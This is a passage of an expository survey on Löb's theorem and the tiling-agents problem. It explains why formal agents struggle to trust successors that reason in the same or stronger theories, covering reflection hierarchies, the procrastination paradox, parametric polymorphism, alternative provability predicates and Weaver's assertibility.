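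| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω as the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 3 | 26 | 2·3² + 2·3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 4 | 41 | 2·4² + 2·4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 5 | 60 | 2·5² + 2·5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 6 | 83 | 2·6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |

The numbers keep growing for a very long time, but Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. The last column shows why. If we write ω for the base, changing the base leaves the ordinal unchanged and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. Ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the sequence must end. The sequence that starts with 4 takes a number of steps with more than 100 million digits.

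Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris proved in 1982 that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem. For each starting number, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and PA also proves that such a proof exists for every starting number. PA+1 can infer from the existence of these PA proofs that every sequence does reach 0, which is Goodstein's theorem. Adding only the axiom that PA is consistent would not be enough, since a consistent theory may still prove, falsely, that some sequence ends.

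Suppose the agent's job is to approve only programs that halt on every input. One program takes a number n and counts the steps in the Goodstein sequence that starts at n. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can approve this program, but its successor in PA cannot, although the successor can prove that the program halts on any particular input. Handoffs between stronger systems in the hierarchy lose similar theorems, about processes that take even longer to end.

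### Accepting no more than one's predecessor

In the chocolate example, where every program in a chain must itself accept chocolate, a program can approve a successor without trusting the successor's theory. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* gives a rule for this and credits it to a correspondent named Wei. Program X accepts program Y if PA proves that Y always accepts chocolate and that Y accepts only successors that X would also accept.

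X accepts a copy of itself, because the copy clearly accepts the same programs. It also accepts a program Y that follows the same rule but uses only a finite part of PA that is strong enough to check X's and Y's code. Let S be the sentence "Y accepts only programs that X accepts", and suppose PA proves S. If Y accepts Z, then PA proves that Z accepts only programs that Y accepts, and so only programs that X accepts. Then X accepts Z too. This shows that PA proves □S → S, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S.

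However, X cannot accept a successor that uses the same rule with PA+1. For example, a program might run the Goodstein sequence starting at n before accepting the nth piece of chocolate, and accept no successors. PA+1 proves that this program always accepts chocolate, but PA does not, so the stronger successor would accept the program and X would not. Under this rule, the chain can continue forever, but no successor can use a stronger theory to accept more than the first program did.

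### A chain with no bottom

A hierarchy with a lowest theory must end there, so we might try one without a lowest theory. MIRI researchers called this design a "waterfall". It is an infinite sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, in which each Tₙ trusts the next because it consists of PA and the reflection schema for Tₙ₊₁.

The definition looks circular, because each theory's axioms mention the next theory, whose axioms mention the one after that. In *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, Stiennon writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits the definition. However, all the theories in that sequence are inconsistent.

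A common informal argument for this is that T₀ can turn its own proofs into proofs in T₁ by raising every index by 1, so T₀ would trust itself. But it is not obvious that PA can show this works for every proof. A proof using Löb's theorem avoids the question. Let I be the sentence "every theory in the chain is inconsistent".

1. Suppose that PA proves I.
2. Every Tₙ includes PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent.
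3. Every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, because it trusts Tₙ₊₁. So every Tₙ is inconsistent, which is what I states.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves □I → I. By Löb's theorem, PA proves I.
5. Steps 2 and 3 now apply without the supposition, so every Tₙ is inconsistent.

Replacing the chain of theories with a chain of languages doesn't help. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers an infinite series of truth predicates, each obeying the truth schema for sentences that contain only later predicates. This resembles Yablo's paradox, in which each sentence in an infinite list states that all later ones are untrue. With these predicates, each theory can prove that the next theory's axioms and rules are sound, which recreates the inconsistent chain of theories.

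The five-step argument uses only the facts that each theory proves the next one consistent and that PA can prove this for every n. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, credit Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay with a theorem showing that the second fact is needed. No program can list a chain of consistent theories for which both facts hold. But a program can list a chain of sound theories in which each theory proves the next one consistent and PA cannot prove that they all do.

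### Herreshoff's repair

Marcello Herreshoff's repair, which appears in the tiling paper he wrote with Yudkowsky, has this form. It makes the trust conditional on a statement ψ(n):

> Tₙ consists of PA and, for every P, the axiom "if ψ(n), and Tₙ₊₁ proves P, then P".

Here ψ(n) means "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF" (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics that is much stronger than PA). If ZF is consistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, and PA can prove each case by checking the number, so every Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁ unconditionally. But PA cannot prove "for every n, ψ(n)", because this states that ZF is consistent. This blocks the step in which PA shows that every theory in the chain trusts the next.

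To see that the new chain is consistent, we first reason inside ZF and suppose that ZF is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a contradiction. The condition in Tₙ's extra axioms is false, so these axioms add nothing and Tₙ proves the same sentences as PA. Its predecessor Tₙ₋₁ trusts Tₙ, so Tₙ₋₁ amounts to PA+1. Repeating this step back to the start of the chain shows that T₀ amounts to PA+n. ZF proves that all the theories PA+1, PA+2 and so on are sound, so it also proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

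Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZF could then verify the proof of a contradiction in T₀. Since ZF proves that either ZF or T₀ is consistent, it would prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove that it is. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so Tₙ would be inconsistent.

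Logicians already had a chain much like this one. Łełyk and Walsh present a version of Albert Visser's 1988 theorem in which each theory trusts the next as long as no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF.

The repair also keeps the proving strength that the finite hierarchy loses. T₀ trusts T₁, which includes PA, so T₀ proves everything that PA+1 proves. T₁ also proves everything that PA+1 proves, for the same reason, so T₀ proves everything that PA+2 proves, and so on. Every theory in the chain therefore proves Goodstein's theorem.

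### A false theorem about ZF

Every theory in Herreshoff's chain also proves that ZF is inconsistent. The proof uses the theories Sₙ, where Sₙ is Tₙ plus the axiom "ZF is consistent".

1. Tₙ proves that if Tₙ₊₁ proves "ZF is inconsistent", then ZF is inconsistent.
2. Sₙ has the axiom that ZF is consistent. So Sₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ does not prove "ZF is inconsistent", which means that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.
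3. If we give PA the same axiom, it can prove ψ(n) for every n at once, and so can prove that step 2 holds throughout the chain.

The theories Sₙ therefore form a chain of the kind that Löb's theorem rules out, so they are all inconsistent. Since adding "ZF is consistent" to Tₙ leads to a contradiction, Tₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

This does not make Tₙ inconsistent, just as the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" does not make PA inconsistent.

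Choosing a different ψ doesn't remove the problem. If PA can check ψ for each n, the theories prove that ψ fails for some n. Replacing ZF with PA would be worse. T₀ would then prove that PA is inconsistent, but it also proves that PA is consistent, because it trusts T₁. So ψ has to be about a theory whose consistency the chain does not prove.

A false belief about set theory can lead an agent with ordinary goals to approve an action that does not achieve them. Suppose the agent considers building a machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF and fills the registers correctly once it finds one. T₀ proves that this achieves the goal, so the agent may build it. If ZF is consistent, the machine searches forever and the registers stay empty. A satisfactory repair was supposed to prevent the agent from approving such an action.

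### The procrastination paradox

The chain can also fail without any such machine. Suppose the goal is to press a button at least once, at any time. At each step, an agent either presses the button or builds a successor and leaves the task to it. Agent n searches for a proof in Tₙ that some later agent will press the button, and presses the button itself if it finds none within a generous time limit.

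1. Agent n can read its successor's program. So it knows that agent n+1 will either press the button or find a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a later agent will press it.
2. In the second case, a later agent will press it, because Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁.
3. So some agent after agent n will press the button, and agent n can leave it alone.

Every agent in the chain reasons this way, so nobody ever presses the button, even though each agent has proved that a later one will. This is the procrastination paradox.

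The agents' mistaken belief about ZF helps explain this. T₀ proves that ψ fails at some point in the chain. An agent at that point could no longer trust its successor, so it would have to press the button itself. No such agent exists if ZF is consistent, but each agent in the chain can consistently believe that one does.

No other choice of theories would make full trust both endless and sound. Łełyk and Walsh report a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh that no program can list an endless chain of 2-consistent theories in which each proves the next 2-consistent. A theory is 2-consistent if it does not refute any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that x and y pass a mechanical test". If T₀ were sound and every theory fully trusted the next, T₁ would also be sound, because T₀ proves T₁'s reflection schema, and so would every later theory by the same reasoning.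 Sound theories are 2-consistent, so the theorem rules out a sound T₀.

Łełyk and Walsh then consider sequences that no program can list. 2-consistent chains exist for some ways of describing such a sequence in arithmetic, but not for others. The positive results are of little use to an agent, since a program has to build each successor. These exceptions disappear for stronger theories, which can also reason about sets of numbers. *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (2021) proves that no endless sequence of suitable sound theories, listable or not, has each theory proving the next sound for sentences that make a claim about every set of numbers.

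A deadline avoids the paradox. If the agents must press the button by step 100, the agent at step 100 cannot leave it to a later agent, and the earlier agents' trust depends on what that agent does. The same is true of any goal that can only fail at a definite step. If the goal is just to press the button eventually, there is no step at which the agents have failed.

Another option is to give less weight to later steps, so that the very distant future hardly matters. Waiting forever then cannot be worth much more than waiting a very long time. But this weighting also makes a civilization that flourishes for long enough and then dies out almost as good as one that never ends, which many people would reject.

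Replacing proofs with probabilities does not automatically help either. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* considers agents that consult a reflective oracle, a device that reports probabilities for the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Each agent presses a button if the oracle reports a probability below 1 that a later agent will. Suppose the probability of a press at step i or later were below 1. The probability of a press after step i would then also be below 1, so agent i would press the button, which would make the first probability 1, a contradiction. The oracle must therefore report, for every step, that the button is certain to be pressed at that step or later. But it can do this while also reporting that no agent presses the button.

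### A sound chain with less trust

The remaining option for an endless chain is to trust the next theory about fewer sentences. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes a version worked out with Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. It keeps Herreshoff's condition, with ZF extended by the axiom of choice, but replaces the reflection schema with a single claim of consistency:

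> Tₙ consists of PA and the axiom "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

The proof that these theories are consistent is almost the same as before. But now they are also sound, because the only new axiom of Tₙ states that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which is true. They don't prove that ZF is inconsistent. Deriving that claim required Tₙ to trust Tₙ₊₁ about the existence of a number with a certain property, and in this version it doesn't.

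Consistency is still enough for Tₙ to trust proofs of sentences of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", because a calculation can refute any false sentence of this form, as we saw with Goldbach's conjecture. An agent can therefore approve successors for goals of this form. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world", provided that a calculation of limited length can determine whether the world still exists at a given time. The paradox does not arise because eventually pressing a button is not a goal of this form.

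Each theory proves the next one's consistency, which the next one cannot prove itself. But Fallenstein argues that this loss eventually stops lowering the theories' strength under a standard measure, which assigns each theory an ordinal. The ordinals along the chain never increase, and they cannot decrease forever, so from some point on they are all equal. The argument applies only to this measure, and the ordinal the theories settle at may be low. Fallenstein conjectures that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA. None of them proves Goodstein's theorem, because PA cannot prove it even when every true sentence of the form "all numbers pass this test" is added as an axiom.

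The chain does not depend on set theory. Fallenstein notes that ψ(n) can instead mean "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in T₀". To accept that all the theories are consistent, we then need only believe that it is safe to add "this theory is consistent" to PA any finite number of times.

### Parametric polymorphism

In each chain so far, the successor reasons in a different theory from its predecessor. Fallenstein's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, uses one theory throughout. It adds a constant κ to the language of PA. This stands for some ordinary number, but no axiom gives its value. Call the new theory Tκ. Its extra axioms, one for each formula P, refer to Tκ itself:

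> If κ > 0 and Tκ proves P, then P holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

So each act of trust reduces κ by one. If Tκ proves "the bridge will stand for κ days", then Tκ can conclude only that, if κ is positive, the bridge will stand for κ − 1 days. If P does not mention κ, the axiom reduces to the reflection principle for P, provided κ > 0.

A theory with its own full reflection schema is inconsistent, so we need to check that this one is consistent. We can show by induction that all its axioms are true of the natural numbers, whatever number κ stands for.

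- If κ is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition κ > 0 is false.
- Suppose that the axioms are true when κ is n. Then everything Tκ proves is also true when κ is n. Now let κ be n + 1. If Tκ proves P, then P is true for the value n, which is κ − 1. So the new axioms are true in this case too.

The proof works because "Tκ proves P" is a claim about a text and does not depend on the value of κ. Löb's theorem is not a problem here because Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0.

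A hierarchy remains, hidden in the value of κ. If we add the axiom κ > 0 to Tκ, the resulting theory proves that Tκ is consistent. If we add κ > 1 instead, the resulting theory proves that Tκ with κ > 0 is consistent, and so on. An agent that reasons in Tκ does not know how many of these levels it has.

#### Safe for κ steps

The agent's goal has to mention κ as well. Suppose it takes an action only if Tκ proves that the action will keep the world safe for the next κ steps. If it finds no such action it does nothing, which we assume is harmless. It considers spending one step on building an exact copy of itself, and reasons in Tκ as follows:

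1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove, because no steps have to be safe.
2. If κ is positive, the copy will act only on a proof in Tκ that its action keeps the world safe for κ steps. By the new axiom, its action will keep the world safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Building the copy takes one step, and the agent can check directly that this step is safe. Together with the κ − 1 steps after it, this makes κ safe steps.

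So the agent approves a successor with the same theory, goal and rule. That successor can do the same, and so on for any number of generations. From outside, we can see that the result holds for every value of κ, so the world is safe for any number of steps, and therefore forever.

The agent cannot draw this conclusion. To get from "safe for κ steps" to "safe for 10 steps", it would have to prove that κ is at least 10, and it cannot even prove that κ is at least 1. More generally, any model of PA becomes a model of Tκ if we let κ be 0, so PA already proves every sentence without κ that Tκ proves. For example, Tκ proves that Goodstein's theorem is true if κ > 0, but it does not prove the theorem itself.

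It is also unclear what κ means to the agent, or why anyone would want safety for κ steps in particular. The designers want the world to be safe indefinitely, but have to use the κ-step goal because the agent can prove things about it. The two goals lead to the same result only because the agent's proofs work for every value of κ.

In the button problem, the natural goal is to press the button within κ steps, where pressing it now always counts. The agent cannot rule out that κ is 0, so it cannot prove that waiting will achieve the goal, and it presses the button at once. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but the agent cannot wait even when it has a good reason to.

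If κ stood for an infinite ordinal, the agent could prove that κ is larger than any natural number. However, the axiom replaces κ with κ − 1, and an ordinal such as ω has no immediate predecessor, so this version would need a different rule at ω, such as replacing ω with some smaller ordinal. If every act of trust still leads to a smaller ordinal, the agent will again believe that the chain ends after finitely many steps.

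## Changing what the system means by "provable"

So far we have changed the successor's theory and kept the ordinary meaning of "provable." We can instead keep the theory and change □, the formula that expresses provability in it. Kreisel's reply to Henkin showed why this could matter, since T can prove different things about two formulas even when they hold of exactly the same sentences.

In this section T is PA, which we assume to be sound. A provability predicate is a formula that T proves of a number exactly when that number is the code of a theorem of T. This definition includes D1 but not D2 or D3. Löb's theorem needs all three, so a predicate that lacks D2 or D3 might let T prove "if P is provable, then P" for some P that T does not prove.

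### Mostowski's exception

The simplest example comes from the logician Andrzej Mostowski:

> P is Mostowski-provable if P is provable and P is not the sentence "0 = 1".

If T is consistent, the second clause excludes nothing, since 0 = 1 has no proof. But T can prove that 0 = 1 is not Mostowski-provable, because the definition rules it out. So T proves the reflection principle for 0 = 1 without proving 0 = 1, and Löb's theorem fails for this predicate.

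Kurahashi (2020), in *A note on derivability conditions*, records that the predicate satisfies D3 but not D2. T proves "if 1 = 2, then 0 = 1", so if D2 held, T would prove that if 1 = 2 is Mostowski-provable, so is 0 = 1. T also proves that 0 = 1 is not Mostowski-provable, so it would prove that 1 = 2 is not either. But for 1 = 2, Mostowski-provability is equivalent to ordinary provability, so T would have proved its own consistency.

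T has therefore gained trust about only a single string of symbols. For every other sentence P, the new reflection principle is equivalent to the ordinary one, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T proves P. Kogure and Kurahashi (2026), in *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates*, also point out that for some sentences A, T cannot prove that A and not-A are not both Mostowski-provable. One example is "0 = 0". T proves that "0 = 0" is provable, but it would have to prove its own consistency to show that "not 0 = 0" isn't.

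This looks like a cheat because the definition would work equally well for an inconsistent theory.

### Rosser's comparison of proofs

J. Barkley Rosser's predicate, from 1936, is less arbitrary:

> P is Rosser-provable if some number codes a proof of P and no smaller number codes a proof of not-P.

If T is consistent, a provable sentence has no refutation, so the Rosser-provable sentences are again just the theorems of T. But T can prove the reflection principle for every sentence it refutes. Suppose T refutes P, and let n be the code of the refutation. No number up to n codes a proof of P, and T can prove this case by case. Any proof of P would therefore come after a refutation of P, so T proves that P is not Rosser-provable.

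In the register example, the agent could not rule out that its successor would "prove" that two zeros were correct. If the successor must also check that no smaller number codes a refutation, T proves the reflection principle for all 169 pairs, so the agent can approve the successor.

But T's argument about two zeros starts by refuting the claim that they are correct. The agent has to work out which pairs are wrong before it can trust the successor about them, and the Vingean principle was meant to exclude this kind of advance checking. The method doesn't help when T can neither prove nor refute that an action achieves the goal.

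It is also doubtful that T has shown what we wanted. According to *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic* (2023), the two kinds of provability coincide if T is consistent. T cannot prove that they coincide for 0 = 1, because it would then prove its own consistency. We wanted to know that there is no proof of 0 = 1, but T has shown only that any such proof comes after a refutation of 0 = 1. Henkin's objection to Kreisel also applies, since a provability formula that holds of the same sentences as the usual one may still express a different proposition.

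By Gödel's theorem, a Rosser predicate cannot satisfy both D2 and D3. D2 can fail because A → B and A may each have a proof before any refutation, while a refutation of B comes before the proof of B obtained by combining those two proofs. This never happens if T is consistent, but T can't prove that it never happens. D3 can fail for a similar reason, since T may have a proof that P is Rosser-provable but be unable to prove that there is no earlier proof that P is not Rosser-provable.

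Which condition fails depends on the order in which we list the proofs. Kurahashi reports that Claudio Bernardi, Franco Montagna and Toshiyasu Arai found orders that preserve D2, and that Arai found others that preserve D3.

The order also affects which form of consistency T can prove. Suppose a proof of A comes first, then a proof of not-A, then a proof of not-not-A. Both A and not-A are Rosser-provable, because each has a proof that comes before any proof of its negation. So the definition alone allows a sentence and its negation to both be Rosser-provable. Arai avoided this by treating not-not-A as the same sentence as A.

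### Feferman's test for axioms

Solomon Feferman changed the description of T's axioms instead of the definition of a proof. In the usual version of his construction, a number x counts as an axiom only if it passes this test:

> x codes an axiom of T, and the axioms of T with codes up to x are consistent with each other.

P is Feferman-provable if it has a proof that uses only axioms that pass a consistency check. An axiom passes if it and the axioms listed before it are consistent together. If T is consistent, every axiom passes. T can also prove of each particular axiom that it passes, because PA proves the consistency of each finite part of itself.

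T proves that no contradiction is Feferman-provable. A proof uses only finitely many axioms, and if they all pass the test, so does the one with the largest code. This means that the axioms up to and including that one are consistent, so the proof cannot end in a contradiction.

Feferman's predicate satisfies D2 but fails D3, and it lets T trust its own proofs much more than the other two predicates do. For example, if G is Goldbach's conjecture, T proves "if G is Feferman-provable, then G", whether or not it proves G. Suppose G were Feferman-provable but false. As we saw, PA would then refute G. The refutation needs only a few basic axioms, and T proves that these pass the test, so not-G would also be Feferman-provable. T can rule out this contradiction, which it could not do with ordinary provability, so it proves that G is true if G is Feferman-provable.

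The same argument works for every sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical test".

An agent cannot easily use this trust, however. It knows that its successor will act only on an ordinary proof. To show that this is also a proof in Feferman's sense, the agent needs to know that the axioms up to the largest one in the proof are consistent with each other. T proves this for each particular limit on the axioms, but not for all limits at once, and the agent doesn't know which axioms its successor will use. The agent could set a limit in advance, but then it would be trusting a finite part of PA, which it could already do with ordinary provability.

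The consistency proof also gives no information about whether T is consistent. T proves only that the axioms that pass the test are consistent, and this is true even for an inconsistent theory, because the test stops accepting axioms as soon as one would cause a conflict.

| Predicate | Satisfies D2 | Satisfies D3 | T proves that 0 = 1 is not provable | T proves, for each A, that A and not-A are not both provable |
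|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mostowski's | no | yes | yes | no |
| Rosser's | for some orders | for some orders, but never together with D2 | yes | for some orders |
| Feferman's | yes | no | yes | yes |

### Which conditions matter

The last column of the table depends on more than D2. Jeroslow (1973), in *Redundancies in the Hilbert-Bernays derivability conditions for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, argues that versions of Hilbert and Bernays's third condition are the crucial ones. That condition concerns calculations, and it led to D3. Jeroslow's argument uses a sentence J that is equivalent to "not-J is provable". In Kurahashi's version, it requires D1 and the general fact behind D3, that T proves A → □A for every Σ1 sentence A (one stating that some number passes a mechanical test):

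1. J is a Σ1 sentence, because it states that a proof exists. So T proves J → □J.
2. By the definition of J, T also proves J → □(not-J).
3. So if T proved that J and not-J are not both provable, it would prove not-J.
4. By D1, T would then prove □(not-J), which is equivalent to J. So T would be inconsistent.

This argument does not use D2. Mostowski's predicate satisfies both requirements, so T cannot prove the stronger form of consistency for it. The argument does not apply to Feferman's predicate because that predicate is more complicated than a Σ1 formula. Calculation can show that a set of axioms is inconsistent, but it cannot in general confirm that one is consistent, so J is not a Σ1 sentence and step 1 fails.

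Small changes to the conditions may not be enough to avoid the second incompleteness theorem. D2 lets T combine provable sentences and replace a provable sentence by one that follows from it. *Refinements of provability and consistency principles for the second incompleteness theorem* (Kurahashi, 2025) shows that T still can't prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable if we keep D3 and replace D2 with two conditions that together require less: if A and B are both provable, so is "A and B", and if T proves A and B equivalent, it also proves □A and □B equivalent. Mostowski's predicate meets the first condition but not the second, because it treats 0 = 1 and 1 = 2 differently although they are equivalent.

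Weakening D3 may not help either. Suppose T proves □A → □□□A instead of □A → □□A, and keeps D1 and D2. Kurahashi's proof of Löb's theorem then uses a sentence M that is equivalent to "if □M and □□M, then P":

1. Suppose □M and □□M. The weakened condition also gives □□□M.
2. So M, □M and □□M are all provable. Together they imply P, so □P holds.
3. If T proves □P → P, it therefore proves "if □M and □□M, then P", which is M.
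4. By D1, T proves □M and then □□M. With M, these give P.

The theorem still holds here, although its internal form, □(□P → P) → □P, may not. Removing one condition therefore sometimes allows more trust, but we have to check that the remaining conditions don't still imply Löb's theorem.

### Montague's limit

None of these predicates gives T the full reflection schema, and no other predicate can. In 1963 the logician Richard Montague published a result that rules it out without using D2 or D3. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence λ that T proves equivalent to not-□λ. Suppose that T also proves □P → P for every P. Then T proves each of the following:

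1. □λ → λ. This is the schema's instance for λ.
2. not-□λ. By line 1, □λ implies λ, and λ implies not-□λ. So □λ implies its own negation.
3. λ. This is equivalent to line 2.
4. □λ. T has proved λ, so D1 applies.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other. Every provability predicate satisfies D1 by definition, so each has a sentence λ for which T cannot prove the reflection principle. For Rosser's predicate, λ is a sentence equivalent to "I am not Rosser-provable", and T neither proves nor refutes it. Dropping D2 or D3 can therefore let T prove the reflection principle for some sentences, including some that T does not prove, but never for all sentences.

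The argument is related to the knower paradox, which David Kaplan and Montague had published in 1960. That paradox concerns a sentence stating that no one knows it. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) observes that Montague's result generalises Tarski's theorem about truth, because any formula that satisfied the truth schema would also satisfy the reflection schema and D1.

That leaves D1, but if we drop it completely, □ no longer covers everything T proves. We then again have trust in a weaker theory, as when PA trusts Robinson arithmetic, which does not help an agent that wants to trust its own theory.

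A more careful version drops D1 only for the reflection principles. *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012) defends this with Gödel's distinction between objective and subjective mathematical knowledge. An argument from outside mathematics, perhaps an empirical one, might convince a mathematician that everything mathematics proves is true. She could then accept each reflection principle while denying that mathematics proves it. Line 4 now fails because the proof of λ used a reflection principle.

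This is consistent if T is sound, and it resembles the earlier theory U, which proves the reflection principles for T but not for itself. The mathematician trusts what she could prove before she accepted the reflection principles, but she has no similar assurance about conclusions that depend on them. She therefore could not approve a successor who reasons as she now does.

### Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge

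Montague's argument also applies to a recent proposal for agents that reason about themselves. Ahrenbach argues that the standard logics of knowledge fail when they allow self-referential sentences, and he proposes two "Löb-safe" replacements. Both drop D3 for knowledge and for belief, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. They replace the usual axioms linking beliefs to each other with the requirement that an agent believe P only if it considers it possible that it knows P.

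For knowledge, written K, both logics keep D2 and two further principles. The truth axiom is KP → P, for every P, and the rule of necessitation allows us to infer KP once we have proved P. These are the reflection schema and D1. Since he allows self-referential sentences about knowledge as well as belief, we may take a sentence λ equivalent to not-Kλ, which in English is "the agent does not know this sentence":

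1. Kλ → λ, by the truth axiom.
2. not-Kλ, because Kλ would imply λ, and λ implies not-Kλ.
3. λ, because it is equivalent to line 2.
4. Kλ, by the rule of necessitation.

Lines 2 and 4 contradict each other, so adding this sentence makes both logics inconsistent. Curry's argument also shows this, since with the sentence "if I know this sentence, then 1 + 1 = 3", either logic would prove that 1 + 1 = 3.

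His proof of safety does not reveal the problem, because it shows only that D3 fails for belief. It uses a diagram of possible worlds in which an agent believes something without believing that it believes it. The diagram contains no self-referential sentences, so it does not show that the logic stays consistent when we add them. Blocking Löb's theorem is not enough if the logic keeps the truth axiom and necessitation.

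The part about belief, however, is compatible with self-referential sentences when taken alone. It has D1, D2 and an axiom that the agent never believes both P and not-P, but no truth axiom. Logicians call this logic KD. *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) reports that some Rosser predicates that keep D2 have exactly this logic, and these predicates are defined in arithmetic, which has self-referential sentences.

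To repair the part about knowledge, Ahrenbach would have to give up something he wants to keep. He considers dropping the truth axiom, but rejects this because almost everyone agrees that knowledge has to be true. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) describes the option of keeping the truth axiom without assuming that the agent knows it. The usual diagrams of worlds don't suit this option, because every theorem is automatically known in them. *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes* (2023) instead adds a separate predicate for truth and uses it to state that whatever is known is true.

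### Payor's lemma

Dropping D3 does not remove every result like Löb's. James Payor, whose chocolate example we met earlier, found one that needs only D1 and D2:

> If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

The proof has six lines:

1. x → (□x → x). This holds in ordinary logic.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the assumption.
4. □x → x. This joins lines 2 and 3.
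5. □(□x → x). T has proved line 4, so D1 applies.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses no self-referential sentence. It uses D2 only at line 2, where a weaker condition, which Kurahashi also studies, would be enough: if T proves A → B, then T proves □A → □B.

If D3 holds, □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent, so Payor's assumption is equivalent to Löb's. Without D3, Payor's assumption can be harder to satisfy. For Feferman's predicate, T proves □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, so Löb's theorem fails. Payor's lemma still holds, because T does not prove □(□(0 = 1) → 0 = 1) → 0 = 1.

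The lemma also applies to a version of the earlier cooperation example. Let x be the statement that two programs both cooperate. Suppose each program cooperates if it finds a proof of □x → x, and ignore limits on the length of the search. If □(□x → x) is true, both programs find the proof and cooperate, so x is true. T proves this implication from the programs' code, so by the lemma it proves x.

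### Reflection as a rule

We could also keep the ordinary □ and treat reflection as a rule of inference:

> Once we have proved □P, we may conclude P.

If T is sound, this rule adds no theorems, because whenever T proves □P, □P is true and so T already proves P. But the rule can make a consistent, unsound theory inconsistent. For example, PA with the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1" is consistent, but with the rule it would prove 0 = 1.

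Even when it adds no theorems, the rule can save a lot of work. The mathematician Nik Weaver describes a machine that has a short proof that P is provable, while every proof of P is too long to write out. Without the rule, the machine cannot act on P. The rule also helps when an assistant that reasons in the same theory reports that it has proved P. Once the machine has established that the report is correct, it can conclude P without checking the proof itself. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, gets the same benefit by allowing the machine to act on □P whenever it may act on P.

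But the rule does not cover proofs that the agent has not yet seen. Before it builds a successor, the agent in the register example can prove only that if the successor writes a and b, then it is provable that a and b are correct. To use the rule, it would need a theorem of the form □P for one particular pair, and it gets one only after the successor exists. The sentence □P → P is more dangerous than the rule but also more useful, because with it the agent could reason about every pair the successor might write.

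Weaver gives two further cases where the rule falls short:

- The machine may prove that A(n) is provable for every number n, and still be unable to prove "for every n, A(n)".
- It may prove "A, or A is provable". Either way A seems to be true, but the machine has proved neither half separately, so the rule does not apply.

We cannot fix the first case by adding another rule. Let A(n) be "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1". T proves that, for every n, A(n) is provable. If n does not code a proof of 0 = 1, a calculation proves A(n). If it does, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). A rule for inferring "for every n, A(n)" from this would give T a proof of its own consistency. So no consistent theory that contains PA can have this rule for its own provability.

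Ignoring the word "provable" when deciding how to act would be no better. PA proves the statement "if PA proves that PA is consistent, then PA proves that 0 = 1". Removing "PA proves that" from both halves of this statement leaves "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

### Weaver's assertible sentences

Weaver's solution is to add a new predicate, "assertible", which is not defined in terms of formal proofs. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. We can write this as As(A). The main axioms are:

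- A → As(A), for every sentence A.
- As(A → B) → (As(A) → As(B)).
- "A or B" is assertible exactly when A is assertible or B is. The same holds for "and".
- "For every n, A(n)" is assertible exactly when A(n) is assertible for every n.

There is no axiom As(A) → A. Weaver regards it as circular, because it would guarantee every justification, including those that rely on the axiom itself. He also does without the law of excluded middle, "B or not-B", for sentences that contain As. Otherwise these axioms would lead to trouble. Let L be equivalent to not-As(L):

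1. Suppose L. Then not-As(L), by the definition of L. But the first axiom gives As(L), which is a contradiction. So we have proved not-L.
2. If we also had As(L) → L, not-L would give not-As(L), which is L. The system would be inconsistent.
3. Without that axiom, we can conclude from not-L only that As(L) is not false. In a logic without excluded middle, this does not imply As(L), so there is no contradiction.

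A last axiom states that all the other axioms are assertible. The system can then prove, as a single sentence, that everything it proves is assertible. The proof goes through an arbitrary formal proof line by line, showing that the axioms are assertible and that each rule preserves assertibility. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system still can't prove that it is consistent.

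Weaver also shows that if the original arithmetical theory is sound, the new system never proves that a false sentence of arithmetic is assertible, or that it is assertible that such a sentence is assertible, and so on. Consistency is not enough, because if we start from PA plus the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1", the new system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

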